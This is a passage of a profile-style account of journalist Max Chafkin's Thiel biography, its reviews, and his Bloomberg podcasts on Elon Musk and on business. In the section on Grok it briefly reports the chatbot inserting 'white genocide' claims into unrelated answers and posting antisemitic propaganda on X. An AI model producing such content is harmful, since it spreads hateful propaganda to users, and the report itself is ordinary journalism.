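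Facebook's conduct is also inconclusive. It left up Trump's post "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which Twitter hid, but it also removed several of his posts and advertisements. Chafkin gave Ritholtz a simpler explanation, that Facebook tolerated right-wing publishers because outrage was good for business. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor turned critic, believed there was a deal, though probably an implied one.

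Thiel apparently told someone that the two sides had an understanding, and their interests did align, but this evidence doesn't show that they made a deal. Chafkin attributes the story carefully at first, but a few sentences later he writes "thanks to the understanding brokered by Thiel", as though he had established that it existed.

### Reviews and his replies

The New York Times named *The Contrarian* a notable book of the year. Even reviewers who disliked Chafkin's judgments tended to respect his reporting. Vander Weyer, in the Literary Review, enjoyed the book and learned a great deal from it, but was glad to spend no more time with Thiel. The Los Angeles Times' *Does billionaire contrarian Peter Thiel contain multitudes?* called the book "entertaining and disturbing" and concluded that Thiel stands only against things, which it described as boring.

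The Atlantic's reviewer (2021) thought the title fit but found problems with the subtitle, "Peter Thiel and Silicon Valley's Pursuit of Power". He noted that Thiel spent $1.3 million on the 2016 election, while the hedge-fund manager Robert Mercer spent tens of millions. He accused Chafkin of twisting the evidence to make Thiel look politically important, while neglecting venture capital, where Thiel's contrarianism had clearly worked. Chafkin would presumably answer that the timing of the money mattered, because Thiel gave when other Republicans were abandoning Trump and lent him some credibility with business. That is plausible, though nobody can measure how much difference the timing made.

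Chafkin had said he wanted to complicate two myths about Thiel. The left saw him as a villainous right-wing billionaire, while Silicon Valley and the right saw him as a libertarian hero out of an Ayn Rand novel. Chafkin told Vator that the two myths were "equally flawed". Several reviewers did not think he had treated them equally. One on Book Marks wrote that Chafkin never credits Thiel with a sincere belief or an honorable motive. Publishers Weekly, which liked the book more, found Chafkin sometimes overwrought and thought he leaned toward seeing Thiel as a "sociopathic nihilist".

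They have a point. Chafkin does complicate the portrayal of Thiel as a villain, but mainly by showing that he is less competent than people think, which is not much of a concession to him. Chafkin admits that he disagrees with Thiel and would have liked to argue with him. When asked about a traffic ticket story that critics said he had sensationalized, Chafkin stood by it and called it innocuous but illustrative.

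Vator's interviewer, Bambi Francisco Roizen, also asked why Chafkin had given so little space to Christianity and to René Girard, the French thinker who theorized that people want things because other people want them. Chafkin answered that Thiel had never talked in depth about the specifics of his faith, and that only Thiel could do so. This is a fair answer about religion but a weaker one about Girard, whose books anyone can read and whom Chafkin himself named to Ritholtz as a source of Thiel's contrarianism. The New Republic's reviewer disagreed with Roizen, asking who cares what Thiel thinks about Girard, except insofar as an intellectual air has helped his reputation. But Chafkin argues that Thiel gave an industry its ideas, so their source seems to matter.

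### The 2025 paperback

Penguin issued a paperback on September 9, 2025, with a new subtitle, "Peter Thiel and the Rise of the Silicon Valley Oligarchs", according to BookFrontier. Penguin Random House advertises it as essential reading "for a post-2024 world" but mentions no new chapter, foreword or afterword, which a publisher would normally advertise. The publisher's description still calls JD Vance "a young Senate hopeful", although he had been vice president for eight months when the paperback came out, and its author note still lists Chafkin as a features editor. The text is probably the same as in 2021, or close to it. The endorsement at the top of the publisher's page is from Brad Stone, Chafkin's editor at Businessweek.

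On August 25, 2024, about a month after Trump picked Vance as his running mate, Chafkin discussed Thiel on *Offline*, a Crooked Media podcast. He talked about what Thiel wanted from the Republican Party, how Thiel had mentored Vance, and how he had emboldened other technology leaders to support Trump openly. In their summary, the producers overstated Thiel's view by writing that he thinks the country would be better off without voting. Thiel did write in 2009 that "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", and Chafkin considers him hostile to democracy. But Thiel later added that he did not want to take the vote away from anyone and simply had little hope that voting would make things better.

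Vance's rise has strengthened Chafkin's case against The Atlantic. In 2021 Chafkin said in The Daily Beast's *The Secret Meeting Between Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel, and Donald Trump* that Thiel wanted to be the Koch brothers of a Trump faction. He also told WhoWhatWhy that Thiel might soon have four allies in a Republican Senate: sitting senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, and candidates Vance and Blake Masters, both of whom Thiel had backed. The forecast overstated Thiel's gains in the short run, since Masters lost in 2022 and the Democrats kept the Senate, but Vance was elected vice president in 2024.

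## Podcasts on Elon Musk and on business

In November 2023, Bloomberg launched *Elon, Inc.*, a weekly podcast about Elon Musk, whom Chafkin had profiled for Inc. 16 years earlier. David Papadopoulos hosted the podcast, and Bloomberg announced Chafkin, the Musk reporter Dana Hull and the technology editor Sarah Frier as regular panelists. The first episode covered Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, and the autoworkers' campaign to unionize Tesla.

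By then Musk was running six companies: Tesla; SpaceX; X, formerly Twitter; xAI, the start-up that makes Grok; Neuralink, which makes brain implants; and the Boring Company, which digs tunnels. The panel covered them as parts of a single business, which is how the podcast got its name.

An episode usually lasted about half an hour and covered several of the week's stories, with a different specialist for each. On June 24, 2025, according to Bloomberg's episode list for *Elon, Inc*, Papadopoulos and Chafkin began by discussing the previous weekend's launch of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin with Kara Carlson, who covers electric vehicles. Passengers' videos showed many traffic violations, but Tesla's stock rose 8.2 percent that Monday. Kurt Wagner, who covers social media, then described how X had reportedly threatened to sue advertisers to make them come back. The hosts finished by discussing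 a rocket explosion and a report that Musk doesn't use a computer.

Chafkin also presented Musk's latest feud in a recurring segment. One week the feud was with Musk's neighbors, and another week it was with Grok, which had disappointed Musk.

Chafkin took over as host when Papadopoulos was away, including for most of July 2025. In May he and Hull interviewed Matthew LaBrot, a Tesla sales manager who had anonymously published an open letter against Musk and then left the company. In August he asked Makena Kelly of Wired what Musk had achieved at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort Musk ran for President Trump. Musk had promised $2 trillion in savings and reported $199 billion, a figure nobody could independently confirm.

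A weekly show can also revisit a story long after a magazine would have dropped it. In August 2025, eight years after Chafkin's cover story on Musk's tunnels, he and Papadopoulos interviewed their colleague Kiel Porter about the Boring Company. Porter had found that fewer than four of the company's planned 68 miles of tunnel in Las Vegas were working. The company's valuation had fallen by about a quarter in two years, to $6.4 billion.

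### The merger of X and xAI

On September 10, 2024, the panel discussed a report that Tesla might give up some future revenue in exchange for xAI's technology. Musk would have been on both sides of that deal, even though Tesla has public shareholders and xAI was his private company. In Bloomberg's *While Musk Fiddles With xAI on Earth, His Head Is on Mars* (2024), Chafkin, Hull and Papadopoulos asked whether Musk thought of all his companies as one giant company.

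Musk merged X into xAI on March 28, 2025. In its notes for the April 1 episode, Bloomberg pointed out that the podcast had predicted the merger the year before. The forecast was good but not very daring, since xAI's chatbot, Grok, already ran inside X.

The panel did not foresee all of the merger's effects. Lenders had financed Musk's purchase of Twitter, and Frier had not expected him to repay them so soon. She later explained that he did it by having xAI absorb X, which made a struggling social network part of a company that investors valued highly.

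In July, Chafkin, Hull and Wagner discussed SpaceX's plan to invest in xAI and the possibility that Tesla would do the same. By February 2026, the show had ended and SpaceX and xAI were merging too, which made the show's premise more literally true than when it started. The Information's *Inside Musk's Merger, Palantir's Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026) put the deal at $250 billion.

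### The break with Trump

In May 2025, Musk told Bloomberg's Mishal Husain that he would spend a lot less on politics. A week later Chafkin, Hull and Wagner debated whether he meant it. He might have been reassuring Tesla's investors while reminding Republican lawmakers how much they needed his money.

On June 5, Musk and Trump fell out in public over the Republicans' tax and spending bill, as Michigan Public's *From bromance to breakup* (2025) describes. The podcast team recorded an emergency episode within minutes of the first insults, and Papadopoulos and Chafkin recorded another the next day.

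By June 17 the two of them were joking that "Musk Always Makes Up With Trump", or MAMUWT, modeled on TACO, "Trump Always Chickens Out", a popular joke about the president's tariffs. Two weeks later Trump was talking about deporting Musk. The joke proved more accurate over a longer period, as Musk was back at a White House dinner that November.

Musk also proposed a third party, the America Party. On July 8, Chafkin questioned whether it had any reliable base. Musk had called Social Security a Ponzi scheme, which was unlikely to attract moderates, and had attacked a president whom many of his potential supporters still liked.

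Chafkin and Ed Ludlow then wrote about the feud in the magazine's July cover story, which described how Tesla, SpaceX and xAI were struggling after the break. They discussed the story on the podcast on July 22. The same-day emergency episode was useful for explaining why the feud might matter, but reporting on its effects took about six weeks.

In September, Chafkin chose Musk's break with Trump as the wildest Musk moment of the show's run. Musk had called for Trump's impeachment only a few months after wearing a hat that said Trump was right about everything. Chafkin called the break "the Elon feud to end all feuds".

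### Grok's antisemitic posts and Yaccarino's exit

For a day in May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. Chafkin discussed the incident on the May 20 show. On July 8, Grok started posting antisemitic propaganda on X, and the next day X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced that she was leaving.

Chafkin called Frier in for a 15-minute emergency episode about Yaccarino's record, plans and timing. In its notes, Bloomberg calls the timing striking but adds that, according to sources, she had been planning to leave for a while. That caution was sensible because, although an executive might well resign over such posts, two events on consecutive days are weak evidence that one caused the other.

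The scandal was little indication of how capable Grok was. Albergotti (2025), in *X lost its CEO, but it hasn't lost Musk*, noted that Grok had become the world's most advanced model that week by a series of benchmarks. Chafkin hosted a discussion of the new version, Grok 4, on July 15. Musk thought it might one day discover new physics, but the feature that drew the most attention was a set of AI companions, including an anime character in pigtails and a corset.

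Chafkin's own recorded complaint is more about X than Grok. In the final episode, he recalled looking up Musk's posts at the office a couple of years earlier, when the site was "really out of control", and seeing something horrible.

### The trillion-dollar offer

On September 2, 2025, Chafkin hosted a discussion of Tesla's new "Master Plan", which put robots ahead of cars. He suggested that there might be "a deliberate effort underway to untangle Elon from the future of Tesla".

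Three days later Tesla's board offered Musk about $1 trillion in pay to stay. According to Bloomberg's *Will Elon Get Paid $1,000,000,000,000?*, he would have to meet targets that included raising Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and delivering a million robots within ten years. Tesla was then worth a little over $1 trillion. Chafkin, Hull and Papadopoulos discussed the terms on September 9, and shareholders approved the package in November.

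Chafkin's theory was wrong, and it was doubtful even when he proposed it. A month earlier, the board had given Musk $30 billion in stock to keep him focused on the company, and Chafkin had discussed the award on the show. He did hedge, saying only that it felt as if there was "a little bit of an effort". In a column he would have had to weigh the theory against the award, and he might have dropped it.

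The September 9 panel also discussed whether Tesla should invest in xAI, and Wagner noted that the shareholder vote would not be binding. A week later, in Bloomberg's *Elon, Inc. Over and Out* (2025), Chafkin made his most developed argument about Musk's AI business, saying that Musk had bet heavily on the AI boom continuing, both through xAI and by turning Tesla toward AI, and that investors had priced both companies accordingly. He considered Tesla "wildly overvalued relative to its business". He thought that if the boom weakened slightly, Musk would not go bankrupt and Tesla would still sell cars, but even a modest change in how investors valued the company could be catastrophic for Musk's position.

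This is plausible, since Musk's fortune consists mostly of shares, and he uses it to finance new companies and political campaigns. The later merger with SpaceX tied even more of his fortune to AI. But Chafkin gave no figure for what Tesla ought to be worth, though he had calculated the average seller's income to the dollar in his Etsy article. When Papadopoulos suggested that bad finances might eventually bring the stock down, Chafkin said he would not feel confident predicting it. That is reasonable, but it means his argument includes no date or price that could prove it wrong.

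### The last episode

Bloomberg released the final episode of *Elon, Inc.* on September 16, 2025. Papadopoulos said Bloomberg was folding the show into *Everybody's Business*, the newer podcast that Chafkin co-hosted. Chafkin compared this to Tesla's takeover of the solar company SolarCity, which he described as a bailout. Papadopoulos also joked that the show was ending because Musk had briefly lost his place as the world's richest person and it didn't cover "second rate billionaires". In its notes, Bloomberg called Musk's departure from the Trump administration a natural conclusion.

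The panel used the episode to judge Musk's last two years, and Chafkin was the least impressed. He said it was hard to find a real success apart from the election of Trump. When Papadopoulos objected that Musk had done well financially, Chafkin answered that Tesla's stock was about where it had been in late 2021 or early 2022.

The comparison was roughly right but covered the wrong period. Tesla traded at about $240 when the podcast started and above $400 when it ended, a gain of roughly 70 percent. The show employed a fact-checker, but in a conversation someone can use a correct statement about 2021 to support a claim about 2023 without anyone stopping him. Hull did answer the larger point, agreeing that Tesla was losing market share but saying that Musk's private companies kept gaining value and his influence kept spreading, so the case for treating them as one empire was stronger than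 ever.

Chafkin thought people might look back in twenty years and decide Musk's decline had begun in this period. He admitted that watching Musk survive one scandal after another had made it hard to imagine what would finish him.

Chafkin was more persuasive about how much credit Musk deserves. Wagner had predicted that Musk would send a person to Mars by 2035. Chafkin thought ten years was plausible, or perhaps a little longer, but objected to calling it Musk's achievement alone. He said that people like to tell the story as SpaceX versus NASA, but that SpaceX is a NASA contractor and someone at the agency had decided to pay it to develop commercial transport.

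Chafkin expected politics to matter most in Musk's future. Tesla's proxy statement said Musk would wind down his political activities, but its chair, Robyn Denholm, had not explained what that meant when Bloomberg Television asked her. Chafkin said he would be very surprised if Musk played no part in the 2026 midterms or the next presidential election, since Musk had money and an ally in Vice President JD Vance.

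When asked what company Musk would start next, the others suggested candy bars and a fertility business. Chafkin instead predicted that Musk would become governor of Texas in January 2031. Musk cannot be president because he was born in South Africa, but he could be governor, which Chafkin thought would probably be more fun.

### Everybody's Business

Chafkin hosts *Everybody's Business* with Stacey Vanek Smith, a former co-host of NPR's *Planet Money*. They first tried it out in the *Elon, Inc.* feed on April 4, 2025, with an episode on Trump's tariffs, and gave it its own feed on May 16.

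The format is similar, with two or three segments, most with a guest, but the hosts can choose any subject in business. In that first May episode, according to Bloomberg's *Everybody's Business*, Amanda Mull, who covers consumer spending, took Vanek Smith around a Target store to show which prices tariffs would raise, and Randall Williams explained why private equity firms were buying into sports teams. The hosts closed with the "underrated story of the week", a regular item about something they think deserved more attention. That week it was the increasingly thick soles of running shoes, which concerned Chafkin, who runs ultramarathons.

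Several episodes have been about the very rich. In June 2025 Vanek Smith asked Chafkin about his feature on Mark Cuban, the billionaire investor from the television show *Shark Tank*, and Cuban's hints at a presidential run. A week later Chafkin and Brad Stone discussed whether resentment of billionaires was boiling over. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, had just won New York's Democratic mayoral primary, and people in Venice were protesting against Jeff Bezos's wedding.

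Several episodes in 2026 covered AI companies. On April 17, Chafkin and Vanek Smith asked Frier why people had become so angry about AI. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone had shot at a city councilman who had approved a data center. On May 1, they talked to Mark Gurman about OpenAI's move into hardware, including whether customers wanted the devices or the company was looking for a distraction. OpenAI was then worth roughly $850 billion and was fighting Musk in court. Bloomberg also describes an episode on why OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir had begun selling clothes.

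Chafkin mostly asks the questions in these segments, and colleagues who cover the companies answer them. On May 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg, he interviewed Matt Zien, who makes films with AI and almost no human cast or crew, about the difference between art and slop. In the same episode, Chafkin and Vanek Smith, who were still hosting the show together, visited a city-run grocery store in Atlanta.
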